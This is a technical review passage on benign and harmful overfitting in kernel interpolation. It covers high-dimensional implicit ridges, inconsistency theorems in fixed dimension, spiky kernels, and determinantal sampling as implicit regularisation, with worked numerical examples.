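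A small r_0/n does not ensure a low test error if the norm of the target is very large. For example, the earlier kernel on a sphere in 100 dimensions has eigenvalues that sum to 1 for each of degrees 1, 2 and 3. With 1,000 samples, E_0 is 1.12. If the target is purely quadratic with power 1 and there is no noise, the interpolator's test error is 0.93, hardly better than the error of 1 from predicting 0. By the argument above, no positive ridge could bring it below 0.83. Zhou and colleagues show more generally that, for sample sizes between two steps of the staircase, E_0 tends to 1 as the dimension grows, but the test error tends to σ² plus all the power of the target in the degrees not yet learned.

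With a fixed kernel and a target it can represent, κ tends to 0 as the sample grows, so the interpolator learns every mode and the difference disappears. The difference matters when the dimension grows with the sample, which is also when benign overfitting is most common.

Data from a related task can help recover more of the signal. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first fit a minimum-norm interpolator to the related data. They then choose the weights closest to that fit, instead of closest to zero, among all those that fit the target task's labels exactly. These weights keep what the target data determine and take the rest from the related task.

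This reduces the missed signal but adds the noise of the second data set. Kim and colleagues work out the balance for p Gaussian features of equal variance. Let S be the squared norm of the true weights divided by the noise variance in the related data, and let D be the squared distance between the two tasks' true weights, divided by the squared norm of the target's. With m related samples, the transfer lowers the expected error if and only if D < 1 and

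S(1 − D) > p/(p − m − 1).

The best number of related samples is

m = p − 1 − √(p(p − 1)/(S(1 − D))).

For example, take 1,000 features, 50 target samples, noise of variance 1 in both tasks, S = 10 and D = 0.4. The interpolator on the target data alone has an excess error of 9.55, against 10 for predicting 0. Using 591 related samples, the best choice, lowers the error to 7.56. Using 950 would raise it to about 22.5, because the first fit would be close to its interpolation threshold.

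If the variance of the related inputs is larger by the same factor in every direction, the added noise term shrinks by that factor and the missed signal stays the same. Kim and colleagues call this a free lunch, though it amounts to having less noisy data, since the labels of the related task then contain more signal for the same noise.

Kim and colleagues prove only bounds for eigenvalues that satisfy the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. Their bound on the added noise contains the reciprocal of the related task's smallest eigenvalue. This reciprocal would be 10,000 for the first kernel above, so the bound can be very loose where overfitting is benign. In their simulations of such cases, with 25 target samples, 75 samples from each of three related tasks and 300 to 1,000 features, the method usually beat fitting the target data alone. When the tasks differed, it was far better than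 one interpolator fitted to all the data. When the input distributions also differed, one of the three related tasks made predictions worse. Kim and colleagues detect and leave out such tasks using cross-validation, which tests each fit on target data held back from training.

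## Which kernels can interpolate noisy data safely, and in what dimensions?

Common kernels can interpolate noisy data safely if the input dimension d is large enough relative to the number of samples n. If d stays fixed while n grows, the Laplace kernel, the Gaussian kernel and many others cannot do so at any bandwidth. A kernel with a narrow spike at zero distance can do it in any dimension, but the spike is a ridge built into the kernel.

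In this literature, a method is consistent if its excess error tends to 0 as n grows, so benign overfitting means that an interpolator is consistent on noisy data.

### Handwritten digits without a ridge

Liang and Rakhlin ran kernel ridge regression on all 45 pairs of digits in MNIST, labelling one digit 1 and the other −1. They used about 10,000 images per pair and a Gaussian kernel whose squared bandwidth was 784, the number of pixels. For every pair, the fit with no penalty had a lower test error than the fits with penalties of 0.1 and 1. For 0s against 1s, the errors with penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1 were 0.54%, 1.01% and 1.71% of the variance of the test labels. For 4s against 9s, one of the hardest pairs, they were 10.2%, 11.6% and 18.1%. When they compared nine penalties from 0 to 1.28, a penalty of zero was best for all but one pair.

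People seldom mislabel handwritten digits, so the experiment hardly tests whether fitting label noise is harmless. It shows that a further ridge was unnecessary on this task. However, the smallest positive penalty on the grid was 0.01, so the experiment would have missed a better value between 0 and 0.01.

### How curvature becomes a ridge

Liang and Rakhlin's theorem explains where the hidden ridge comes from in high dimension. It covers kernels of the form k(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d), where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the inner product, d is the input dimension and h is a smooth function. Let t be the average variance of the input coordinates.

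For two different training inputs, ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d is close to 0, typically of order 1/√d. Near 0 a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so the kernel entry is about h(0) + h′(0)⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d. For an input paired with itself, ⟨x_i, x_i⟩/d is close to t, which is not small, so the entry is h(t) where the straight line would give h(0) + t·h′(0). The difference appears only on the diagonal, so

K ≈ h(0)·11ᵀ + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d + qI, where q = h(t) − h(0) − t·h′(0)

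and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The kernel matrix is that of a linear kernel with an intercept, plus a ridge of q. Noureddine El Karoui proved this approximation in 2010, and Liang and Rakhlin worked out how fast the error shrinks as d grows.

The number q is the difference at t between h and its tangent at 0. For h(s) = exp(s) and t = 1, q is e − 1 − 1, or about 0.72. For the linear kernel, h(s) = s, it is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the linear kernel has no such ridge. q also depends on the scale of the inputs. With the exponential kernel, it is about 0.15 at t = 0.5 and 0.005 at t = 0.1.

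This is the earlier split into head and tail. The exponential is 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, and q is the sum of the quadratic and higher terms at s = 1. Those terms correspond to polynomials of degree 2 and above, and there are far too many of these to learn when n is about as large as d. In 784 dimensions, the terms add 0.72 to the similarity of an input with itself but typically only about 0.0006 to its similarity with a new input. The interpolator can therefore use them to fit the noise at the training inputs with little effect elsewhere.

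The theorem assumes that d/n stays between two constants, that the inputs are linear combinations of independent coordinates, that the largest variance in any direction is at most 1, and that the target lies in the kernel's function space. For centred inputs, it bounds the variance of the interpolator, up to a remainder that vanishes as d grows, by

(8σ²/d) Σ_j ℓ_j/(r + ℓ_j)², where r = q/h′(0)

and the ℓ_j are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. With a linear kernel r is 0, and an eigenvalue of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum. With the exponential kernel and t = 1, it adds 0.002. The curvature thus removes the small singular values that cause the peak at the interpolation threshold.

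The bias bound is ‖f*‖² times a quantity that is small when the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fall quickly. One can compute the bias and variance bounds from the training inputs and guesses at σ² and ‖f*‖, without a test set.

The bounds trade off against each other, as bias and variance do under an explicit ridge. Liang and Rakhlin evaluated them for the kernel exp(2⟨x, x′⟩/d), using 500 samples in 100 dimensions and three patterns of input variances.

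| How fast the input variances fall | r | Variance bound (units of σ²) | Bias bound (units of ‖f*‖²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.005 | 14.3 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Slowly | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.6 |

Interpolation does badly when the data have the same variance in every direction and n is proportional to d. Liang and Rakhlin note that the interpolator's variance is then large, not only the bound on it. This agrees with the staircase, where the noise terms stay constant if n is proportional to a whole power of d. Both bounds vanish when d is much larger than n and t is about (n/d)^(1/3), but a t that small requires most directions to have little variance.

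### Why low dimension is different

The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ), has a kink at zero distance, but a version of the theorem covers it when d is proportional to n. In one dimension, we can calculate by hand how noise affects interpolation with this kernel.

When the inputs lie on a line and are close together, the Laplace interpolator is almost a straight line between neighbouring points. At a fraction u of the way from one input to the next, the label noise ξ_1 and ξ_2 at those inputs contributes (1 − u)ξ_1 + uξ_2 to the prediction. This has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over u. More samples shorten the segments but do not change this average, so the excess error never falls below 2σ²/3.

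In d dimensions, balls centred on the training inputs never overlap if each has a radius of half the distance to the nearest other input. If the inputs are spread evenly, the balls fill about 2^(−d) of the space, however many samples there are. That is half of the space in one dimension, an eighth in three and about a thousandth in ten. An interpolator that varies smoothly from one label to the next stays close to a noisy label over a region like one of these balls, so it is wrong by a fixed amount over a fixed share of the space.

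Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, prove that interpolation with the Laplace kernel is inconsistent in any odd dimension. They assume a smooth non-zero target, label noise of +1 or −1, and an input density bounded above and below on a ball. With probability close to 1, the excess error is then at least a positive constant for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth from the data doesn't help.

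The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. If the bandwidth is at least about n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbours, the interpolator can't change fast enough to return to the target between the training inputs. If the bandwidth is much smaller than that, the interpolator falls back towards 0 between the training inputs, so its squared error is at least about 3% of the target's power.

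### How far the negative results reach

Later papers extend the result to kernels described by their smoothness. A Sobolev space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. It is the function space of some kernel if s is greater than d/2. The Laplace kernel's space has order (d + 1)/2.

*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) proves that interpolation is inconsistent in every fixed dimension d if the Sobolev smoothness s is between d/2 and 3d/4. In three dimensions this range is 1.5 to 2.25, which includes the Laplace kernel (s = 2). In two dimensions it is 1 to 1.5, and the Laplace kernel (s = 1.5) falls just outside it.

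*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022), by Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, studies kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels. With training inputs on a regular grid, the interpolator does not converge to the target function unless that function is zero, even if the bandwidth is chosen using the data.

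Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, cover a wider class, which includes neural tangent kernels on a sphere. They need eigenvalues that fall as i^(−a) for some a > 1, together with a condition on the modes that bounded modes satisfy. Their argument starts from the variance of kernel ridge regression, which is of order

σ² (δ/n)^(−1/a)/n.

They prove that this variance estimate remains accurate for ridges as small as δ/n = n^(−a+ε), for any ε > 0, where it equals σ² n^(−ε/a). Reducing the ridge further can only increase the variance, so the interpolator's excess error falls more slowly than any power of n. As Li and colleagues point out, the theorem does not prove inconsistency, because the error could still shrink like 1/log n.

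Two results narrow this gap. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that kernel interpolation is always inconsistent in certain norms slightly stronger than the mean square. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves inconsistency in mean square for inner-product kernels on a sphere when the kernel's function space is a Sobolev space of any order above half the sphere's dimension.

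Haas and colleagues also show that a function can overfit harmfully without fitting the data exactly. Under Buchholz's condition on s, the excess error stays above a positive constant for any function whose training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the interpolator's. Such functions include those learned by kernel regression with too small a ridge and by gradient descent stopped too late.

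*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent result, which goes beyond kernels by measuring derivatives by their p-th powers for any p ≥ 1. When p is not 2, no kernel corresponds to the norm, and the interpolator with the smallest norm is no longer a linear function of the labels. Interpolation is still harmful if the order k of the derivatives is between d/p and 1.5d/p, which for p = 2 is Buchholz's range.

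The proof builds an interpolator by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training input. Each bump reaches at most halfway to the nearest neighbour, so the bumps don't overlap. The minimum-norm interpolator can't have a larger norm than this function. This limit prevents its value from moving away from a noisy label much faster than the bumps do, so it remains wrong around a fixed share of the training inputs.

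The theorem also covers interpolators with a norm up to g times the smallest, and the lower bound on the excess error is then proportional to

g^(−pd/(kp − d)).

With d = 3, p = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling the allowed norm makes the guaranteed error 64 times smaller. Rougher interpolators might therefore do much better.

### How much does it cost?

Inconsistent interpolators can still predict reasonably well. In d dimensions, the Laplace kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−a) with a = 1 + 1/d, and Mallinar and colleagues derived a limiting test error of aσ² for such eigenvalues. That is 1.33σ² in three dimensions and 1.1σ² in ten. This limit assumes Gaussian features and is only approximate. In one dimension, for example, it gives 2σ², whereas the straight-line calculation gives 1.67σ². *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024)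 finds that in fixed dimension the Laplace kernel avoids catastrophic overfitting and the Gaussian kernel does not. The inconsistency theorems show only that the excess error stays above some positive constant. Haas and colleagues note that their method does not easily reveal how this constant depends on d.

Sample sizes in practice may also be too small for the limit to matter. *Interpolation and Learning with Scale Dependent Kernels* (Pagliana, Rudi and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error of Matérn kernels, a family that includes the Laplace kernel and has Sobolev function spaces. It shows that the error can fall as long as n is less than exponential in d. For the Laplace kernel, the turning point is at about n = 2^(d/2), or a million samples in 40 dimensions, up to a factor that depends on the domain. Beyond it, a bandwidth proportional to n^(−2/d) keeps the noise term bounded, but the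 error stops falling.

The gain before the turning point is small. With the tuned bandwidth, their bound on the noise term falls as n^(−2/d), so halving it takes n = 2^(d/2) samples, or about a million in 40 dimensions.

### Adding spikes to the kernel

Haas and colleagues found a way round the negative results. They add a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ·exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ),

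where ρ is the height of the spike and γ its width. If no two training inputs are within a few widths of each other, the spikes add ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, so K ≈ K_smooth + ρI. At a new input, the spikes have died away. The prediction there is almost that of ridge regression with the smooth kernel and a ridge of ρ, while at each training input the spike makes up the difference to the label.

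For the two nearby inputs from the start, with labels 1 and −1, spikes of height 0.1 give the same matrix as a ridge of 0.1. The resulting function fits both labels exactly and matches the ridge fit away from the spikes.

The spikes must be narrower than the distance between the closest pair of inputs, which is of order n^(−2/d). For 1,000 inputs spread over an interval of length 1, that is about a millionth. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 it is about 0.25, so a spike there need not be very sharp. (The theorem asks for a width smaller again by a logarithmic factor, about 16 in this case.)

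With suitable spike heights and widths for each n, the interpolator is consistent in any fixed dimension, under mild conditions on the data. If the target is smooth enough, the error also falls at the best possible rate, up to a factor of log² n. In a demonstration with 15 points on a circle and a noise variance of 0.25, the ordinary Laplace kernel predicted poorly, while the version with spikes came close to the best possible error.

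This does not contradict the negative results. When the smooth part and the spikes both use Laplace kernels, the new kernel allows exactly the same functions as the Laplace kernel but assigns them different norms. Its interpolator has a very large norm under the Laplace kernel, and the negative theorems do not cover such functions. The set of functions a kernel allows therefore does not determine whether its interpolator is safe.

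A spiky kernel still needs tuning, because the right value of ρ depends on the noise, just as the right ridge does. Haas and colleagues conclude that overfitting in Sobolev spaces is neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful if one chooses the kernel well. Their construction shows that benign overfitting is possible in low dimensions, but it is no more accurate than ordinary ridge regression.

### The Gaussian kernel as its bandwidth changes

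In fixed dimension, the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically when its bandwidth is fixed, but in practice people reduce the bandwidth as they collect more data. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro, in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* (2024), asked whether this helps when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With n such inputs, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart.

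For the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), the eigenvalues are nearly equal for polynomials of degree well below 1/γ and fall very quickly for degrees well above it. About γ^(−(d−1)) modes have nearly equal eigenvalues, and how this number compares with n determines whether the kernel can interpolate noisy data safely.

- If γ is much larger than the typical spacing, the flat part has far fewer than n modes. The interpolator has to fit the noise with modes whose eigenvalues are falling steeply, and the test error grows without limit. For large n it exceeds √n·σ², which is 100σ² at 10,000 samples.
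- If γ is much smaller than the spacing, far more than n modes share the n units of learnability almost equally, and each gets very little. The test error stays finite, but in the limit it is no better than that of predicting 0 everywhere.
- If γ is proportional to the spacing, the test error stays bounded but exceeds (1 + η)σ² + μ‖f*‖², where η and μ are positive constants and ‖f*‖² here means the target's mean square. With enough noise, this too is worse than predicting 0.

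Therefore, no choice of bandwidth makes the interpolator consistent. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether a bandwidth proportional to the spacing can beat predicting 0 when there is little noise.

All these results concern the risk formula and depend on its Gaussian assumption. Medvedev and colleagues note that the formula may fail for neural tangent kernels in fixed dimension, but that experiments support it for the Gaussian kernel. The inconsistency proof for grid data doesn't rely on the Gaussian assumption, so it supports the main conclusion independently.

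### How fast must the dimension grow?

Medvedev and colleagues also keep the bandwidth fixed and let the dimension grow. When n = d^α, they recover the known result that overfitting is benign if α is not a whole number and tempered if it is.

Suppose instead that d = log₂ n. The numbers of modes up to successive degrees are now too close together for n to be far above one and far below the next. In 20 dimensions, n is 1,048,576, while there are 834,900 modes up to degree 7 and 2,877,875 up to degree 8. The first count is 80% of n, and n is 36% of the second, so both shares are large enough to let noise through. These shares don't shrink as d grows. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no inner-product kernel on the sphere overfits benignly at this rate, provided its eigenvalues are not too small. With 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, n lies between 101 and 5,150 modes, and the shares are only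 10% and 19%.

Overfitting with the Gaussian kernel is benign in the limit if d = 2^√(log₂ n), which grows slightly faster than log₂ n but more slowly than any power of n. Both rules give 16 dimensions when n = 2^16, but when n = 2^64 the logarithmic rule gives 64 and the faster one gives 256. The interpolator can also learn a wider range of targets at this rate, because the target can be a polynomial whose degree increases with d, whereas n = d^α limits the degree to at most α.

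In the table, d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of samples.

| Kernel | Dimension | Verdict on noisy data | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-product kernel with curvature | d proportional to n | Safe if the input variances fall at a suitable rate; unsafe if they are all equal | Liang and Rakhlin |
| Linear | d close to n | Unsafe, because curvature adds no ridge | Hastie and colleagues |
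| Laplace, any bandwidth | Fixed and odd | Not benign | Rakhlin and Zhai |
| Sobolev kernel, s between d/2 and 3d/4 | Fixed | Not benign | Buchholz |
| Gaussian, fixed bandwidth | Fixed | Catastrophic | Mallinar and colleagues |
| Gaussian, bandwidth changing with n | Fixed | Tempered at best, and often no better than predicting 0 | Medvedev and colleagues |
| Gaussian | d = log₂ n | Not benign | Medvedev and colleagues |
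| Gaussian | d = 2^√(log₂ n) | Benign | Medvedev and colleagues |
| Gaussian and similar inner-product kernels | n = d^α | Benign if α is not a whole number, otherwise tempered | Medvedev and colleagues |
| Ordinary kernel plus narrow spikes | Any fixed d | Benign if the height and width of the spikes suit n | Haas and colleagues |

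## How does the choice of sample points change the regularisation?

An interpolator must be steep between nearby inputs with different labels, so a sampling design that seldom picks such inputs together regularises the fit, even when the ridge is 0. For determinantal point processes, one family of such designs, the average of the ridgeless fits over the random subsets exactly equals the ridge regression fit on all the data.

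The setting is a pool of N inputs with an N-by-N kernel matrix K and a label for each input. The learner picks a subset C of the pool and interpolates only the labels in it, which gives

f_C(x) = k_C(x)ᵀ K_CC⁻¹ Y_C,

where K_CC, k_C(x) and Y_C are the parts of K, k(x) and Y that belong to C.

### Diverse subsets and their ridge

A determinantal point process, or DPP, chooses the subset C with probability

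Pr(C) = det(K_CC/α) / det(I + K/α).

The determinant measures how different the chosen points are. For two points with similarity s it is 1 − s² (before the division by α), which is 1 for unrelated points, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0 for identical points. The number α > 0 sets the size of the subsets, and a smaller α gives larger ones. The chance that point i is in the subset is its ridge leverage score, the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + αI)⁻¹. These scores add up to the average size of the subset, which is

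Σ μ_i/(μ_i + α),

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of K. This sum is also known as the effective dimension. It has the same form as the equation for the implicit ridge. If new inputs come uniformly from the pool, the kernel eigenvalues are μ_i/N, and α/N is exactly the implicit ridge κ for a sample of the average size.

Mutný, Dereziński and Krause (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Block Coordinate Algorithms with Determinantal Sampling*, and Fanuel, Schreurs and Suykens (2020), in *Diversity sampling is an implicit regularization for kernel methods*, independently proved that

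E[K_CC⁻¹] = (K + αI)⁻¹.

On the left, K_CC⁻¹ fills the rows and columns of the chosen points, and all other entries are zero. Multiplying both sides by k(x)ᵀ and Y gives the average prediction of the interpolators on the left and the prediction of ridge regression on the whole pool, with ridge α, on the right.

The proof uses two facts about determinants. The determinants of all the blocks M_CC of a matrix M, including a 1 for the empty subset, add up to det(I + M). Also, for any vector v,

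det(M) · vᵀM⁻¹v = det(M + vvᵀ) − det(M).

Take α = 1, since dividing K by α covers the other cases. The average of v_CᵀK_CC⁻¹v_C is the sum of det(K_CC) · v_CᵀK_CC⁻¹v_C over all subsets C, divided by det(I + K). By the second fact, each term in the sum is det((K + vvᵀ)_CC) − det(K_CC). By the first, the terms add up to det(I + K + vvᵀ) − det(I + K). Dividing by det(I + K) and applying the second fact to I + K gives vᵀ(I + K)⁻¹v. Because this holds for every v, the average of K_CC⁻¹, padded with zeros to full size, equals (I + K)⁻¹. The argument works because a subset with nearly identical points has a huge inverse and a tiny determinant, and these cancel when the DPP samples each subset with probability proportional to its determinant.

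Two points with similarity 0.9 are enough to check the result. With α = 0.1, the determinants of the four subsets are 1, 10, 10 and 19, which add up to 40. The table gives the prediction at the first point for two sets of labels.

| Points chosen | Probability | Prediction, labels 1 and 1 | Prediction, labels 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
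| Both | 0.475 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Ridge regression on both points with a ridge of 0.1 also predicts 0.95 and 0.5. The average fit keeps 95% of what the two labels share and half of their difference, although every fit in the table exactly matches the labels it was fitted to. Raising α to 1 lowers the average sample size from 1.45 points to 0.75, and the average fit then keeps 66% of the shared part and 9% of the difference.

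α cannot be written as a formula in the average size, but Mutný and colleagues give a simple guide. If α is the sum of all eigenvalues of K from the k-th onwards, the average size is below k. This is the tail sum that earlier gave an upper bound on κ.

### Moving the ridge from one direction to another

In practice a user usually wants a fixed number of points. A fixed-size DPP chooses among the subsets of size k only, again with probability proportional to det(K_CC). Schreurs, Fanuel and Suykens (2020), in *Ensemble Kernel Methods, Implicit Regularization and Determinantal Point Processes*, worked out the average inverse for this case. It has the same eigenvectors as K, but each eigenvector has a ridge of its own. For the eigenvector with eigenvalue μ_i, the ridge is

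e_k / e_(k−1),

where e_k is the sum of all products of k different eigenvalues, leaving out μ_i.

The share of a direction that the average fit recovers can be calculated more easily from the products of every set of k different eigenvalues. It is the sum of the products that contain that direction's eigenvalue, divided by the sum of all the products.

Suppose we sample two of three points, where two have similarity 0.9 and the third is isolated, with similarity 0 to both. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 for the average of the two near-duplicates, 0.1 for their difference and 1 for the isolated point. The DPP weights each pair of eigenvalues by its product, and the three products are 1.9, 0.19 and 0.1, which add up to 2.19. The pairs that include the isolated point's eigenvalue have products 1.9 and 0.1, so the DPP recovers 2/2.19, or 91%, of that point's label on average. Uniform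 sampling, which picks each pair of points with probability 1/3, recovers 67%.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Share recovered, uniform | Share recovered, DPP | Ridge, uniform | Ridge, DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the near-duplicates | 1.9 | 97% | 95% | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| Isolated point | 1 | 67% | 91% | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Difference of the near-duplicates | 0.1 | 37% | 13% | 0.173 | 0.655 |

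The average inverse changes most for the difference between the near-duplicates, falling from 3.67 under uniform sampling to 1.32 under the DPP. Uniform sampling picks both near-duplicates a third of the time, while the DPP picks both 9% of the time. When both are picked, the fit reproduces any difference between their labels.

The shares in each column add up to 2, the number of points chosen. By the conservation law of Simon and colleagues, no design can change this total, only how the fit's capacity is divided between directions. The DPP shifts capacity from the difference between near-duplicates, where labels mostly disagree because of noise, to the isolated point. If the target changed sharply between the two near-duplicates, uniform sampling would learn the change better.

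The number of points sets the overall amount of regularisation. Schreurs and colleagues prove that when a fixed-size DPP samples k points, the ridge in every direction is at most the sum of the eigenvalues from the k-th onwards, so taking more points lowers this bound. In the example the bound is 1.1, well above the actual ridges. A DPP whose sample size varies but averages two points has the same ridge, 0.23, in all three directions.

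Rhee (2026), in *Exact Calibration and Sharp Risk Geometry for Volume-Sampled Ridge Regression*, asks when ridge fits to random samples of exactly n points reproduce, on average, the ridge fit to all N points, whatever the labels. Rhee studies linear regression on p features and gives the small fits their own penalty, which also enters the determinant in the sampling probabilities. A suitable penalty exists, and is unique, if and only if n is larger than the effective dimension of the full fit. When n is at least p, this penalty lies between (n − p + 1)/(N − p + 1) and n/N times the full penalty. For 20 of 100 points, 5 features and a full penalty of 10, that is between 1.67 and 2. The small fits can use less than the proportional penalty of 2 because the sampling also regularises them.

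The sample can even have fewer rows than features. In Rhee's example, the full fit has two features, four rows and an effective dimension of 9/13, so a single row is enough. The penalty for a single row is proportional to 1 minus the effective dimension, so it vanishes as the effective dimension rises to 1, and the fit to the row is then ridgeless.

### One subset is not the average

Someone who labels 50 points has only one subset, and its fit can be far from the average over subsets. With the labels 1 and −1 in the first table, the prediction is 0, 1 or −0.9, while the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.82. Averaging the fits from ten independent subsets would reduce the standard deviation to 0.26.

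Fanuel and colleagues tried to show that a single subset is usually close to the average. For any vector w of length 1, they prove that w_CᵀK_CC⁻¹w_C differs from its average by at most

√(48 N log(5/ε)) / μ_min

with probability at least 1 − ε, where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. But w_CᵀK_CC⁻¹w_C always lies between 0 and 1/μ_min, so it can never differ from its average by more than 1/μ_min. For a pool of 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, the bound is 470 times as large as that. Since the square root is always above 1, the result says nothing about any single subset. Fanuel and colleagues acknowledge that 1/μ_min may be large and suggest that a sharper argument could improve the bound.

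In the two-point example, the true spread is wide. Along the difference of the two points, w_CᵀK_CC⁻¹w_C is 10 if the subset contains both points, 0.5 if it contains one and 0 if it is empty. The average is 5.

Two quantities that matter for single fits do have exact averages, because each is linear in K_CC⁻¹. One is the bracket in Epperly's bound on the noise-free error,

k(x, x) − k_C(x)ᵀK_CC⁻¹k_C(x).

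At pool point i, the bracket's average under the DPP is α times the point's ridge leverage score. This follows from a formula by Fanuel and colleagues for the error in approximating K. If the labels contain no noise, the expected squared error of a single interpolator at that point is therefore at most α‖f*‖². With probability at least 0.9, the bracket is at most ten times its average.

The other quantity is the squared norm that noise adds to the interpolator. For noise of variance σ², it averages σ² times the trace of (K + αI)⁻¹. In the two-point example this is 5.5σ², compared with 10.5σ² for always fitting both points, though some of the reduction comes from using fewer points. In the three-point example both designs use two points, and the average is 4.8σ² for uniform sampling and 2.7σ² for the DPP. So diversity makes a single fit less sensitive to noise on average.

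Rhee's results show that changing how the subsets are sampled cannot remove the variation between their fits. When the small fits average to the full fit, the expected squared error of a small fit exceeds that of the full fit by exactly the small fit's variance across subsets. With two or more features and subsets smaller than the whole pool, this variance is zero only if every nonzero row has label 0.

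Stronger results about single fits exist for large independent samples. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) shows that traces computed from one large sample are close to the values predicted from κ. *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2023) describes the whole distribution of the ridgeless solution in high dimensions, not only its mean, using a ridge estimator with a positive penalty in a simpler Gaussian model.

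### A design for which the theory is exact

The formulas for κ and L_i relied on the assumption that features behave like independent Gaussian variables. Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2020), in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*, found a design for which part of the theory holds exactly without this assumption. Most users of DPPs want samples that differ from independent ones, but Dereziński and colleagues use a determinant to construct a design that behaves almost like independent sampling and can be analysed exactly.

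The surrogate design applies to linear regression on p features. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix Σ, and let κ be the implicit ridge for n samples, with n < p.

1. Draw a random number of inputs from a Poisson distribution with mean 1/κ, restricted to at most p.
2. Draw that many inputs independently, and call the resulting data matrix X.
3. Reweight the probability of each possible X by det(XXᵀ).

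The average number of inputs is then exactly n. In the running example, with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001, κ is 0.011 when n = 100. The Poisson mean is about 91, and the reweighting raises the average to 100 because it gives more weight to larger sets of inputs.

Drawing a Poisson number of rows simplifies the determinants. With a fixed number k of independent rows, the average of det(XᵀX) is k(k − 1)…(k − p + 1) · det(Σ), which is less than the determinant of the average matrix, k^p · det(Σ). If k is a Poisson variable with mean γ, the average of k(k − 1)…(k − p + 1) is γ^p, so the average determinant equals the determinant of the average matrix. A similar argument shows that the average of det(XXᵀ) is e^(−γ) det(I + γΣ), which takes the place of det(I + K) in the proof for a pool.

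The first result is that the average of the minimum-norm weights is

(Σ + κI)⁻¹ E[y x].

These are the weights of ridge regression on the entire distribution with a ridge of κ, so the average fit recovers exactly a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of mode i. The result assumes no model of the labels and holds for any input distribution from which p or fewer draws are always linearly independent.

The second result is a formula for the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true weights w*, for noise of variance σ²:

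σ²(1 − Π L_i)/κ + κ w*ᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹w* for n < p,

σ² · trace(Σ⁻¹) for n = p,

σ² · trace(Σ⁻¹) · (1 − e^(p−n))/(n − p) for n > p.

Here Π L_i is the product of all the learnabilities. When every eigenvalue is 1, this product is (n/p)^p, which is negligible except very near the interpolation threshold. The rest of the formula is then the double-descent curve of Hastie and colleagues, so their limit is almost exact at finite sizes under the surrogate design. The table compares the noise term for 100 features with these eigenvalues to the standard result for independent Gaussian inputs.

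| Samples n | Surrogate design (units of σ²) | Independent Gaussian inputs (units of σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 99 | 63 | infinite |
| 100 | 100 | infinite |
| 101 | 63 | infinite |
| 110 | 10.0 | 11.1 |

Near the interpolation threshold, the matrix of independent sample points is sometimes almost singular, and these rare cases make the expected error infinite. Weighting samples by the determinant makes these cases count so little that the peak in the error becomes finite. Away from the threshold, the independent and determinant-weighted designs nearly agree, because independent Gaussian points in high dimension are already well spread out.

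Dereziński and colleagues prove that the difference vanishes as n and p grow in a fixed ratio other than 1. They assume that the inputs are built from independent, light-tailed components and that the covariance eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. These conditions exclude the cases in which overfitting is benign, where p grows much faster than n and the small eigenvalues tend to 0.

They also compared the formulas with simulations of independent Gaussian inputs, using 100 features, σ² = 1 and a true weight vector of squared length 1. The eigenvalues were either equal or followed one of two exponentially falling sequences. The simulated errors closely matched the surrogate formula in all three cases. When the eigenvalues fell fast, the interpolator did better than predicting 0 for some sample sizes below 100, which never happens with equal eigenvalues at this noise level. The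 length of the average weight vector also matched its formula, growing linearly with n for equal eigenvalues and along a curve for the others.

In a further test they used four kinds of eigenvalue decay, each with a largest eigenvalue 10,000 times the smallest, and raised the number of features, p, from 10 up to 1,000. The relative gap between the surrogate formula and independent sampling shrank in proportion to 1/p throughout. They conjecture that this rate holds for Gaussian inputs in general. Measuring the bias needed up to two million simulated data sets, so that part stopped at smaller p.

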